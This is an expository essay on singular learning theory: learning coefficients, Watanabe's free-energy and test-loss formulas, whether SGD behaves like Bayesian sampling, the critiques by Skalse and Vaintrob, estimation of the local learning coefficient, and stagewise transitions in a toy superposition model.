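Here $b(u)$ is positive, and $|g'(u)|$ accounts for how the new coordinates stretch volume. λ is the smallest value of $(h_j+1)/2k_j$ over all coordinates and all local patches, and $m$ is the largest number of coordinates that share this value in one patch. The loss $a^2b^2$ needs no change of coordinates. Both coordinates have $k = 1$ and $h = 0$, so λ = 1/2 and $m = 2$. For $a^2+b^2$, setting $a = u$ and $b = uv$ turns the loss into $u^2(1+v^2)$, with a stretching factor of $u$. The coordinate $u$ then has $k = h = 1$, so λ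 = 1, as before.

The local learning coefficient (LLC) uses the same volume law, but counts only settings near one solution. It can differ between solutions that compute the same function. *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (2024) explains that λ for the whole model is the smallest LLC among the best settings, so the LLC at any one of them is an upper bound on λ.

### Free energy and test loss

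The free energy of a model is minus the logarithm of the total posterior weight before rescaling:

$$F_n = -\log\int e^{-nL_n(\theta)}\varphi(\theta)\,d\theta$$

If you ignore sampling noise for a moment, it is easy to see how λ comes in. Settings with an excess loss below about $1/n$ keep most of their prior weight, and the weight of the others falls off exponentially. The integral is therefore roughly $e^{-nL_n(\theta_0)}$ times $V(1/n)$. Taking minus the logarithm gives Watanabe's formula:

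$$F_n = nL_n(\theta_0) + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O_p(1)$$

The last term is random and stays bounded as $n$ grows. Sampling noise makes the proof difficult, because standardising the noise in the usual way gives 0/0 at the best settings. Hironaka's coordinates solve this problem too.

The formula rests on several assumptions:

- The examples are independent draws from one fixed source.
- The parameters lie in a closed and bounded region, and the loss is analytic there (it equals its own power series around each point).
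- The prior is smooth, and for the usual values of λ it must be positive at the best settings.
- Around the best settings, the average squared difference in log-probability between a setting and the best one is at most a constant times the excess loss. Watanabe calls this relatively finite variance.

The variance condition holds if the model contains the true distribution exactly or if the model is regular. It can fail when the model is singular and does not contain the true distribution, and then the free energy behaves differently. The variance condition seems the most doubtful assumption for real networks, since presumably no network reproduces exactly how people label photographs. ReLU networks such as the running example are also not analytic, although the theory extends to some non-analytic losses.

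The formula for test loss follows from the free energy. A Bayesian learner predicts by averaging over all parameter settings, weighted by the posterior. Its loss on the next example is exactly the amount by which that example raises the free energy, $F_{n+1} - F_n$. Since $\lambda\log(n+1) - \lambda\log n$ is about $\lambda/n$, the expected test loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[G_n] = L(\theta_0) + \frac{\lambda}{n} + o\!\left(\frac1n\right)$$

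where the last term shrinks faster than $1/n$. The subtraction is only a heuristic, because the free energy formula has an error term that could swamp a difference this small. Watanabe proves the result separately under the same assumptions.

λ does not by itself give the gap between test and training loss. The expected training loss of the same averaged predictions is about $L(\theta_0) + (\lambda - 2\nu)/n$, so the gap is $2\nu/n$. Here ν is another quantity, the singular fluctuation, which comes from how much the log-probabilities of the data vary across the posterior.

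The law is also about averaged predictions. Watanabe shows that in singular models, picking the single setting with the lowest training loss instead of averaging gives lower training loss but higher test loss. The law therefore does not apply directly to a network trained by SGD.

### What this means for counting parameters

In the standard setting λ is at most $d/2$, half the number of parameters. The loss is smooth and has its minimum at $\theta_0$, so near $\theta_0$ the excess loss is at most a constant times the squared distance from $\theta_0$. Every parameter setting within a distance proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of $\theta_0$ therefore has an excess loss below ε. These parameter settings fill a ball whose volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/2}$, so $V(\varepsilon)$ cannot shrink faster than that. If $J$ is degenerate, λ is strictly less than $d/2$.

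The value of λ depends on the prior. Jeffreys' prior, popular among statisticians who want to avoid personal judgement, is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix. It is zero exactly where this matrix is degenerate, so it excludes the most plentiful solutions and makes λ at least $d/2$.

The running example has 1,209,866 parameters and 50,000 images, so $d/2n$ is about 12. Assigning equal probability to all ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3. For the λ/n law to give an excess loss of 0.1, λ would have to be 5,000, which is less than 1% of $d/2$. 50,000 images may also be too few for the law to be accurate in such a large model. But the calculation shows that a Bayesian learner could generalise well with far more parameters than examples, if λ were small enough.

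λ can in fact be that small relative to the parameter count in at least one case. Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, studies a wide network with one hidden layer of tanh neurons, when the true function is zero and the outputs are pure noise. He compares a learner that keeps the hidden weights at random values and fits only the output weights with one that learns both. With $H$ hidden neurons and $N$ outputs, the fixed version is regular and its expected excess test loss is about $HN/2n$. For 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden neurons the results are:

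| | Parameters learned | $d/2$ | Excess test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden weights fixed | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | about $500{,}000/n$ |
| Hidden weights learned | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 | at most about $13{,}737/n$ |

Learning twice as many parameters cuts the excess loss by a factor of at least 36. This is strong evidence against counting parameters, but the setting is the most favourable one, because every neuron is redundant when the true function is zero. The theorem also holds only when there are many more examples than hidden neurons, and for a single output and many inputs the bound is no better than the result for fixed weights. On a real task, the learner would also have to fit a nonzero function. Watanabe assumes that the two learners make similar errors on the non-redundant part, because that comparison is difficult.

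### How more data can change the favoured solution

So far there has been one best function. In practice, a simple solution that fits slightly worse often competes with a complicated one that fits better. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework*, handles this by dividing the parameter space into regions. If the best setting in region $k$ has loss $L_k$ and learning coefficient $\lambda_k$, then to leading order

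$$F_n \approx \min_k\,\{\,nL_k + \lambda_k\log n\,\}$$

The region with the smallest value gets almost all the posterior weight. Because $n$ grows faster than $\log n$, which region has the smallest value can change as data accumulate.

Suppose the simpler solution has λ = 10 and the other has λ = 50, but the simpler one's loss is 0.01 higher. Compared with the other solution, its free energy is $0.01n$ higher because of its worse fit and $40\log n$ lower because of its lower complexity.

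| Training examples | Cost of worse fit | Saving from lower λ | More posterior weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 276 | simpler |
| 10,000 | 100 | 368 | simpler |
| 43,000 | 430 | 427 | about equal |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 461 | better-fitting |

The switch comes abruptly, at about 43,000 examples. Around that point, another 1,000 examples multiply the odds in favour of the better-fitting solution by nearly 9,000. The exact point depends on terms this calculation leaves out and on chance differences between datasets.

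The solution with the lowest free energy does not always have the lowest test loss, as Watanabe also points out, so a Bayesian learner does not always find the solution that generalises best. In this example, the λ/n law gives the simpler solution an excess test loss of $0.01 + 10/n$ and the better-fitting one an excess of $50/n$. The better-fitting solution predicts better beyond 4,000 examples. At 20,000 examples its excess loss is 0.0025, compared with 0.0105 for the simpler solution, but the posterior is still almost entirely on the simpler one.

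Each row of the table is a finished posterior for a different amount of data. Training time does not appear in the formula, so the table does not show how a model changes during training. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) uses SLT to compare solutions on a fixed dataset, and explicitly treats when SGD moves from one to the other as a separate question about optimisation.

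These switches also require the hidden layer to learn. If the hidden weights are fixed, the output layer always combines the same functions, and Watanabe concludes that the posterior does not jump in this way.

### Networks for which λ is known

To calculate λ exactly, you need to know the true function and find Hironaka's coordinates. Mathematicians have done this for only a few kinds of network.

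Linear networks, which multiply the input by one matrix after another with no nonlinear step, are the best understood. A linear network with two matrices is reduced-rank regression. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) gives a formula for the learning coefficient of a linear network with any number of layers and any widths. The table applies this formula to networks with ten units in every layer and no offsets, when the true output does not depend on the input.

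| Weight matrices | Parameters | $d/2$ | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 37.5 |
| 5 | 500 | 250 | 30 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 500 | 27.5 |

All four networks can compute the same functions, but the deeper ones have more parameters and a smaller λ. A product of several small matrices is very small, so many more parameter settings bring a deep network's output close to zero. Beyond ten matrices, λ stays at 27.5. If the true function instead needs all ten dimensions, λ is 50 at every depth. Adding offsets raises λ by half the number of outputs.

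Aoyagi sees the fall in λ as one theoretical reason why deep linear networks are effective. That seems fair for a Bayesian learner when the true function is simple. But a single matrix can compute anything a ten-layer linear network can, so the result cannot explain why depth helps on real tasks.

Aoyagi also treats networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. A ReLU network is linear within any region of input space where the same units are active, so she can divide the hidden units into groups, apply the linear formula to each group and add up the results.

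For tanh networks with one input and one output, Watanabe quotes an exact formula for the case where the true function is zero. When the number of hidden neurons $H$ is a perfect square, it simplifies to $\lambda = \sqrt H/2$. A network with 100 hidden neurons has 200 parameters but a λ of 5, and quadrupling its width only doubles λ.

*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives bounds for a much wider range of smooth activation functions and uses a shopping analogy that makes this square root easier to understand. The power series of tanh contains $x, x^3, x^5$ and so on. To compute the zero function, the network has to cancel the coefficient of each power. Each coefficient is an item whose price is the power, because small incoming weights make the high powers negligible. The budget is the number of incoming weights on spare neurons.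 With 100 spare neurons, you can buy the ten items priced 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19, which cost exactly 100 together. λ is half the number of items, or 5.

The same method gives the LLC in the earlier two-neuron example, where the truth is a single neuron. If the spare neuron has zero weights on both sides, the LLC is 3/2. If its incoming weight copies the other neuron's and its outgoing weight is zero, the LLC is 5/4. The smaller value is λ for the whole model, compared with $d/2 = 2$. With one input and one output, copying gives the smaller value for up to eight spare neurons, the two values are equal at nine, and zero weights give the smaller value beyond that.

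Kurumadani's bounds match the known exact values when there is one input, but they can be loose when there are more inputs. For reduced-rank regression with ten units in each layer and a true function of zero, the bound is 50, while the exact value is 37.5. *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) takes an earlier approach that uses only best settings away from the crossings. This approach is easier to apply, but Kurumadani notes that for some three-layer networks it gives bounds far above the known values.

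Some singularities do not lower λ. *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (Graziani, 2026) shows this for polynomial networks, whose neurons raise their input to a fixed power. The simplest computes $b\,a^r x^r$, with $r$ at least 2. If the true function is zero, λ is $1/(2r)$. For any other function, λ is $1/2$, because multiplying $a$ by some number and dividing $b$ by the $r$-th power of that number doesn't change the function, which leaves one effective parameter.

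More generally, let $k$ be the number of parameters minus the number of continuous symmetries of this kind. Graziani proves that λ is exactly $k/2$ if, at every setting that computes the true function, each change outside the symmetries alters the function to first order. This holds even where the set of functions that the network can compute crosses itself. If only $r' < k$ independent changes have a first-order effect at one of the settings, then λ is at most $(k + r')/4$, which is smaller than $k/2$. (The theorem excludes functions that a smaller network could compute, such as zero in the example above.)

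Continuous symmetries alone reduce λ very little in a large network. In the running example, you can rescale each of the 512 hidden units, and you can add the same amount to all ten scores in 513 independent ways without changing the predicted probabilities. These symmetries remove only 1,025 of 1,209,866 dimensions. For λ to be small enough to explain good generalisation, most of the reduction has to come from neurons that are idle, duplicated or otherwise redundant for the task, so the reduction depends on the data.

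*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds λ exactly for any excess loss that is a polynomial in two parameters. The number of steps grows at most with the square of the polynomial's degree. The algorithm handles deep polynomial networks as long as they reuse the same few weights. Researchers estimate the LLC by sampling for networks with millions of free parameters, and they can check their estimates against exact values like these.

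## Does singular learning theory apply to networks trained by gradient descent?

Watanabe's theorems describe a Bayesian learner that averages its predictions over the posterior as the amount of data grows. The running example is a single setting of 1.2 million parameters that SGD found using 50,000 images. To apply the theorems to it, you have to assume that SGD ends up roughly where the posterior has most of its weight, and that 50,000 images are enough for the large-$n$ formulas to be accurate. To explain generalisation, you also have to assume that a low λ goes with functions that do well on real tasks. You can only estimate λ, because nobody can calculate it exactly for such a network.

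### SGD and the posterior

*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) describes how SGD with a constant learning rate first moves toward a minimum of the loss and then keeps bouncing around nearby, because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. In the long run, its positions follow a fixed distribution centred on the minimum. The paper proposes choosing the learning rate and other settings so that this distribution comes close to the posterior.

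For a single weight you can work this out by hand. Suppose the loss near the minimum is $\tfrac a2\theta^2$ and the batch gradient has a random error with variance $s^2$. Each step shrinks θ by a factor of $1-\eta a$ and adds noise with variance $\eta^2s^2$. The two effects balance when the variance of θ is about $\eta s^2/2a$. The posterior is proportional to $e^{-na\theta^2/2}$, so its variance is $1/na$. The two agree if

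$$\eta = \frac{2}{n s^2}$$

With many weights, one learning rate has to work for every direction, so the gradient noise needs the same variance in all of them. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) gives the general condition that the noise must be the same in every direction and at every point in parameter space. If this condition held, the probability of finding SGD near one minimum rather than another would depend on their free energies, and SLT would apply directly.

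Real gradient noise does not meet this condition, and the mismatch is worst in singular models. If the model contains the true distribution, then at the best parameter setting, the variance of a single example's gradient in any direction equals the curvature of the loss in that direction. If one direction has 100 times less curvature than another, its gradient variance is also 100 times smaller. The posterior spreads ten times as far in the flatter direction, but SGD spreads equally far in both. In the two-neuron network of the last section, $b_2$ has no effect when $a_2 = 0$, so the posterior spreads along the whole line $a_2 = 0$. But every batch gradient for $b_2$ is zero there, so SGD does not move along the line.

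The LessWrong post *My impression of singular learning theory* takes it as a basic fact that SGD settles into a Bayesian-style distribution. An objection in the comments makes this seem hasty. The commenter accepts that SGD is drawn to broad basins, but sees no mechanism that would draw it to the points where several basins intersect. SLT adds a preference for these points to older ideas about broad basins.

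SGD could still find the same functions as a Bayesian learner, even if it moves differently inside a basin. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), using tasks with two classes. They identified each function by the labels it gives to a fixed test set. With 100 test images, for example, a function is a string of 100 zeros and ones, so there are about $10^{30}$ possible functions.

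They drew random starting weights, trained the network until it first classified every training example correctly, and recorded the string. They repeated this between 10,000 and a million times per experiment to estimate the probability that SGD finds each function. The Bayesian counterpart is the probability that randomly drawn weights compute the same function, given that those weights fit the training set. Nobody can sample this directly, so they approximated it with a Gaussian process, which a Bayesian network becomes when its layers are infinitely wide.

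The two probabilities agreed closely for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, film reviews and radar data. They also agreed for Adam and other variants of SGD. The Bayesian probabilities of functions that fit the training data varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and SGD usually found the few most probable ones, which had low test error. Mingard and colleagues concluded that SGD is not the main source of the bias towards functions that generalise. SGD still has smaller effects. For example, changing the batch size shifted the probabilities under Adam, and changing the learning rate could compensate for this.

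This is good evidence that SGD and a Bayesian learner prefer similar functions on these tasks, but weaker evidence for SLT. An experiment with a million runs cannot measure probabilities far below one in a million, so the comparison covers only fairly likely functions. The Gaussian process also has a fixed similarity function between inputs, so its hidden layers learn nothing, whereas the switches between solutions that SLT predicts require hidden layers that learn. And because the experiment compares functions, it cannot show whether SGD prefers the more degenerate of two parameter settings that compute the same function. Mingard and colleagues also mention that Wenzel and colleagues found larger differences in 2020 when they approximated the posterior of finite-width networks by sampling.

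Later evidence is patchy. The mathematician Daniel Murfet, who leads much of the work on SLT and deep learning, discussed it with Filan in a 2024 podcast interview, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. In a toy model he and his colleagues studied, SGD seemed to favour the same solutions as the posterior. Researchers have also observed that deep linear networks with small starting weights learn a simple approximation first and then add complexity in steps, as SLT would predict for a Bayesian learner as data accumulate. But Murfet regards the general relationship as unclear and does not expect anyone to settle it soon. He thinks the analogy is most plausible when training could lead to either of two similar solutions, such as two ways of adding one feature. If the solutions are far apart in parameter space, the outcome depends on the whole path of training, and the posterior may provide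 little information about that path.

### How much data is enough?

The theorems apply to a fixed model as the number of training examples, $n$, goes to infinity. They might be of little use for understanding a network with more parameters than examples, even if the learner were perfectly Bayesian.

The loss $a^2b^2$ on the unit square is a simple test. It is zero along two edges of the square, and SLT predicts that the posterior will concentrate at the corner where they meet. The calculation from the last section also gives the speed. Among settings with an excess loss below $1/n$, the share for which both $a$ and $b$ are below 0.1 is:

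| Examples | Share near the corner |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 18% |
| 100 million | 55% |
| $10^{20}$ | 81% |

The concentration is slow because every point on the two edges has the same λ, 1/2, and the corner differs only in having a higher multiplicity. Concentration is faster when λ differs. In the two-neuron network, the LLC is 5/4 at the best points and 3/2 at some others. With 10,000 examples, this difference favours the best points by a factor of about 10, apart from constants.

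Joar Skalse, who worked on the comparison by Mingard and colleagues, gives a similar example in which the concentration never happens. If the loss is $\min(a,b)$, the share near the corner stays at about 10% however much data there is. This loss has a kink, so it is not analytic. ReLU networks have kinks too, and Skalse doubts that a few highly singular points will dominate their posteriors.

Dmitry Vaintrob makes a more general objection in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. He accepts that the theorems are true and that, for any fixed network, they give the right answer with enough data. But when a network has many parameters, the errors can be very large at realistic amounts of data, and in the worst case the data needed to guarantee a good approximation grow exponentially with some power of the number of parameters. He admits that such worst cases often don't occur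 in practice.

Vaintrob's other point is that λ depends on exact redundancy. In the linear network from the last section, with two weight matrices and ten units in every layer, λ is 37.5 if the true output does not depend on the input. It is 50 if the true function depends on all ten input dimensions, even if each effect has a strength of only 0.001. Nobody could tell these cases apart with 10,000 examples, because detecting such weak effects takes many more than a million ($1/0.001^2$) examples. In the second case, a Bayesian learner would therefore behave for a long time as though λ were 37.5. Vaintrob argues that exact redundancy almost never survives small imperfections in the architecture or the data, so the true λ of a realistic network may be close to that of a regular model.

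Treating every weak effect as zero rescues the theory if there is a clear gap between strong and weak effects. But Vaintrob says that in real weight matrices most of the strengths (the singular values) follow a power law, in which the $i$-th largest is roughly $i^{-\alpha}$ with α between 0.3 and 0.5. At α = 0.5, the 100th singular value is 0.1 and the 101st is only half a per cent smaller, so there is no natural cutoff. He reports that when such a matrix is the target of a two-matrix linear network, the SLT formula does not even give the right power law for the free energy. He leaves out the calculation, so this claim is harder to assess than the rest of his case.

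He also cites a study of modular addition, in which a network adds numbers as on a clock face. A mean-field calculation correctly predicts how a Bayesian learner behaves on this task. Each neuron's weights are approximately drawn independently from the same distribution, and the free energy depends on that distribution rather than on any single degenerate point. The resulting estimate of λ comes from an integral and need not be rational, whereas SLT requires λ to be rational.

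In the comments on Skalse's criticism of SLT, Murfet responds to worries about the limit by saying that experiments have to settle whether the formulas work at a given $n$. He says the free energy formula did surprisingly well in his toy model with fairly little data. In the interview he adds that terms the formula leaves out, including the one that contains the prior, were not negligible in that model.

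Vaintrob's objection seems right about λ itself, but it does less to undermine the idea behind λ. The volume of settings with excess loss below $1/n$ is well defined for every $n$, and a Bayesian learner will favour solutions with a large volume whether or not that volume follows a power law. *My impression of singular learning theory* makes a similar point by replacing continuous weights with a finite list of possible values and counting how many compute each function. This requires no exact singularities, and the paper notes that networks have kept working as engineers have lowered the precision of their weights. However, you lose the simple formula that lets you calculate λ from the architecture and use it at any $n$. Vaintrob also values many experiments labelled as SLT, but he would describe them as measuring thermodynamic quantities such as heat capacity, which remain meaningful when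 the singular approximation fails.

### Does a low λ mean a good function?

Skalse thinks SGD is close enough to Bayesian sampling for SLT's purposes. His main objection, in the 2023 LessWrong post *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, would apply even to an ideal Bayesian learner.

Skalse infers from the random-labels experiment that networks must be biased towards functions that do well on new data. He takes these to be simple functions, roughly those that a short program can compute. The bias matters only when data are scarce compared with what the network can express, because unlimited data would rule out the bad functions anyway. According to SLT, the posterior eventually favours solutions with low λ. To conclude that these solutions generalise well from limited data, we must also assume that a low λ goes with a simple function, and Skalse argues that the theorems don't guarantee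 this.

His counterexample is a model with 15 parameters that computes polynomials:

$$f(x) = \theta_1x^4 + \theta_2\theta_3x^3 + \theta_4\theta_5\theta_6x^2 + \theta_7\theta_8\theta_9\theta_{10}x + \theta_{11}\theta_{12}\theta_{13}\theta_{14}\theta_{15}$$

Suppose the only training example is $x = 1$, $y = 1$. The functions $1$, $x$, $x^2$, $x^3$ and $x^4$ all fit it, and the constant seems the most sensible guess. But Skalse says $x^4$ has the lowest λ, because it leaves the most parameters free to vary. This learner would therefore be biased towards complicated functions, even though it satisfies the assumptions of SLT.

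The details need correcting. If the inputs take at least five different values, the excess loss behaves like the sum of the squared errors in the five coefficients. Each coefficient then contributes 1/2 to λ, whether or not its true value is zero, so λ is 5/2 for all five functions. Only the multiplicity differs, at 11 for $x^4$ and 7 for the constant. The higher multiplicity favours $x^4$ through the much smaller $\log\log n$ term.

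But Skalse's conclusion still holds. If you replace each product of $k$ different weights with a single weight raised to the power $k$, λ is about 1.14 for $x^4$ and 1.54 for the constant. And with little data, his original model is heavily biased towards $x^4$. If every weight has a uniform prior between 0 and 1, the settings that put all five coefficients within 0.1 of their targets have about nine million times as much prior probability for $x^4$ as for the constant, because the product of five weights is rarely close to 1. This bias comes from the prior and from how the parameters determine the function, and λ does not capture it.

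Several replies call the example artificial, which Skalse accepts. One commenter says real networks may behave better because spare neurons lower λ, as in the two-neuron network, so λ is lower for functions that a small network can compute. Skalse agrees that λ probably tracks simplicity in neural networks. He objects that this is an extra assumption about networks and the world, and that once you make it you can explain generalisation without SLT. That last claim seems too strong, because a bias towards simple functions does not by itself give a rate such as λ/n. But you can only use the rate to predict generalisation in advance if you have a way to know λ.

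In the comments, Murfet answers that λ measures how much more precisely you have to specify a particular model's parameters to get closer to the truth. It was never meant to measure how complicated a function is in the abstract. He thinks SLT comes close to explaining how a model with far too many parameters can generalise at all, given that criteria like the BIC would penalise it heavily, though gaps remain, such as the difference between SGD and the posterior. He treats why neural networks in particular generalise well on the data people care about as a separate question. There, he thinks SLT only replaces the question of why test error is low with the question of why λ (and, for some kinds of error, the singular fluctuation) is low. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism.

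Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objects to another of Skalse's claims, that SLT abstracts away from the prior and from how parameters determine functions. λ depends on both, as well as on the true distribution, so the counterexample gets its result precisely because the theory takes the odd parametrisation into account. Foré also regards the λ/n law as a satisfying result about Bayesian learning. He suggests that the dispute would be clearer with a table of what people want and what SLT currently provides, which might look like this:

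| | What people want to explain | What SLT describes |
|---|---|---|
| The learner | one network trained by SGD | an average over the whole posterior |
| The error | its test error | the expected loss of the averaged predictions |
| The data | the examples they have | the limit as examples accumulate |
| The result | why error is low on real tasks | how error depends on λ |

Foré is right that λ reflects the parametrisation, but this does not answer Skalse, who wants to know which parametrisations give a low λ on real tasks. Murfet similarly conceded to Filan in 2024 that test error resembles the Gibbs error, which is the expected error of one setting drawn from the posterior, more than it resembles the error of averaged predictions. But nobody has shown that these draws resemble the endpoints of SGD, and it is unclear how the number of examples in the theorem relates to the number of training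 steps. So Watanabe's theorems explain how a large Bayesian model can generalise well, but Skalse is right that they do not explain why neural networks do.

### Estimating λ

The λ of a large network is out of reach on paper, but Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, propose a way to estimate the LLC at a trained solution $\theta^*$. You perturb the weights randomly in a particular way and see how much the loss rises:

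$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\Big(\text{average of } L_n(\theta) \text{ over samples near } \theta^* \;-\; L_n(\theta^*)\Big), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\log n}$$

The samples come from a version of the posterior with weights proportional to $e^{-n\beta L_n(\theta)}$, where β is the inverse temperature. Because β is below 1, the data count less and the samples spread more widely than in the ordinary posterior.

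This works because of the volume law. If the volume with excess loss below ε grows like $\varepsilon^\lambda$, the amount of parameter space with excess loss close to ε is proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}$. Multiplying by the weight $e^{-n\beta\varepsilon}$ gives a gamma distribution with mean $\lambda/(n\beta)$, so multiplying the average excess loss by $n\beta$ gives λ. For 50,000 images $n\beta$ is about 4,620, so an LLC of 1,000 would correspond to an average rise in loss of 0.22. This choice of β comes from Watanabe, who showed that the average loss at this temperature matches the leading terms of the free energy.

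To generate the samples, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Starting at $\theta^*$, each step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac h2\Big(n\beta\,\nabla L_{\text{batch}}(\theta) + \gamma(\theta-\theta^*)\Big) + \sqrt h\,\xi$$

where $h$ is the step size and ξ is fresh Gaussian noise of equal size in every direction. The gradient pulls the weights towards lower loss and the noise pushes them away again. If $h$ is small and the batch noise is negligible, the time spent in each region eventually becomes proportional to its weight. This is the balance that ordinary SGD fails to strike, because its noise comes only from the batches. Each sample costs about as much as one SGD step.

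The term with γ pulls the weights back towards $\theta^*$, so that the samples describe this solution and not a distant one. Some such choice of scale is unavoidable, as *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes, because a larger neighbourhood may include a more degenerate solution. A strong pull also hides flat directions. In a direction with curvature $a$, the contribution to the estimate is

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta a}{n\beta a+\gamma}$$

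which is close to 1/2 if $n\beta a$ is much larger than γ and close to zero if it is much smaller.

Lau and colleagues checked the method on deep linear networks, for which Aoyagi's formula gives the true value of λ. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters. They were also accurate at solutions SGD had found, even though the theory requires an exact minimum of the loss on new data. This surprised Murfet, who told Filan that he had been very pessimistic about sampling at this scale. Nobody can map the full posterior of a large network, but λ may depend on features of the posterior that are comparatively easy to detect. Murfet warns that deep linear networks are less degenerate than networks with nonlinear units, so the method may not be as accurate on nonlinear networks.

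*From Global to Local* (2025) used deep linear networks to benchmark samplers, in four sizes from 100,000 to 100 million parameters. The most accurate estimates came from versions of SGLD that adapt the step size separately for each weight, as the optimisers RMSProp and Adam do. The large networks have specially constructed weights. For more typical weights, calculating the true LLC requires solving a series of integer optimisation problems, which limited that part of the benchmark to networks with about 10,000 parameters. The exact values in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* can be used to check estimates outside linear networks, but only for models with two free parameters. That paper also notes that SGLD is not guaranteed to converge, and that calibrating it without known values can take a lot of computation.

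In practice, researchers choose the settings by trial and error. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports that the sampler needed tuning to give numerically stable estimates. According to *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025), researchers often use temperatures other than $1/\log n$ because SGLD behaves better at them.

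*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) gives a full set of settings for a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. It uses $n\beta = 30$, $h = 0.00005$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, with eight independent runs of 4,000 steps, and discards the first 2,500 steps of each run. These values were chosen after a sweep over the settings, and the loss was checked to make sure it had levelled off.

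With the $1/\log n$ rule, $n\beta = 30$ would correspond to only about 150 examples, so the samples probe the loss at a coarse scale. The estimate also depends on the run length. After 2,500 steps, the samples have reached 98% of their final variance in a quadratic direction with curvature 1, but only 31% in one with curvature 0.1, so the estimate partly misses the flatter direction. An LLC estimate therefore describes the loss surface at a scale the researcher chooses, and may be far from the limit that defines λ. This fits Vaintrob's view that LLC estimates are useful measurements whether or not SLT's formulas apply.

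Lau and colleagues also trained ResNet18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. A higher learning rate, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next) all lowered the LLC and raised test accuracy. Stronger weight decay also lowered the LLC. Training loss fell to zero in most of these runs, so it could not have distinguished the networks. These results are encouraging, but they show a correlation across a few settings, varied one at a time. They leave the same doubt about causes as the sharpness results of Jiang and colleagues.

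Nobody knows the true LLC of ResNet18, so Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates only between similar networks. Murfet similarly thinks the absolute values for language models are probably wrong, but he is more confident that a change in the estimate during training reflects a real change inside the network.

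## Does singular learning theory explain sudden changes during training?

Training loss often stays almost flat for a while and then drops quickly, and sometimes the network gains a recognisable new ability at the same time. The posterior can also change abruptly, as in the earlier example, where it moved from a simple solution to a better-fitting one at about 43,000 examples. Researchers who apply SLT to deep learning therefore suspect that training passes through stages, in each of which the network moves between regions of parameter space with different losses and LLCs.

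No theorem establishes this, because Watanabe's result describes what happens as the amount of data grows, not as training proceeds. SGD also has to move through the parameters between two regions, while the posterior can shift its weight directly from one to the other. Hoogland's strategy in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025) is to model SGD as an idealised Bayesian learner, derive predictions and check whether they hold for networks trained by SGD. He acknowledges that this leaves a gap, so the case for stages rests on experiments.

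### Polygons in a toy network

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied a network small enough to compare both kinds of change. It squeezes six numbers into two and then tries to restore them:

$$f(x) = \max(0,\; W^\top W x + b)$$

The matrix $W$ has two rows and six columns, so you can draw it as six arrows in a plane, one for each input. Only one input is nonzero at a time. Chen and colleagues proved that the loss has critical points (places where its gradient is zero) at which the arrows form a square, a pentagon or a hexagon. Three of these solutions matter most here:

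| Solution | Loss | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon that ignores the sixth input | 0.0687 | 7 |
| Pentagon with a constant guess for the sixth input | 0.0618 | 8.5 |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 |

For these solutions, λ is half the number of parameter directions that the solution constrains. The network has 18 parameters, and rotating all the arrows together has no effect, so the hexagon constrains 17 directions and λ is 17/2. The first pentagon leaves three more parameters free: the sixth arrow's two coordinates and its offset.

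The free energy formula predicts that the posterior moves from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 examples. Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior for ten datasets of each size and saw the switch between 600 and 700 examples, so the formula succeeded here with a modest amount of data.

They then trained the network by SGD on 1,000 examples, starting near a square so that it would pass through several poor solutions. The loss fell in steps, with plateaus at the values they had calculated for the critical points, and the estimated LLC rose at each drop. Another 400 runs, started from posterior samples, showed the same general pattern. The LLC changed at the same time as the loss, so it gave no early warning. Chen and colleagues defined the stages using the critical points and the plateaus in the loss, not the LLC. For the most degenerate solutions, the LLC estimates were in the right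 order but negative, which a true LLC cannot be.

The clearest switch in the posterior, from pentagon to hexagon, never appeared under SGD. Chen and colleagues suggest that it may happen, but rarely. One sequence they did observe ended at the pentagon with the constant guess. That solution has the same λ as the hexagon and a higher loss, so a Bayesian learner with 1,000 examples would usually have ended at the hexagon.

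Chen and colleagues accept that the two kinds of transition need not be connected. They propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which holds that whenever SGD jumps from region A to region B, the two regions also swap places in the posterior's ranking at some amount of data. As in the earlier example, this swap usually happens if B has a lower loss and a higher λ. The hypothesis is therefore close to the claim that the LLC rises whenever the loss drops. Every jump they observed fits the hypothesis, except possibly two for which their analysis was inconclusive.

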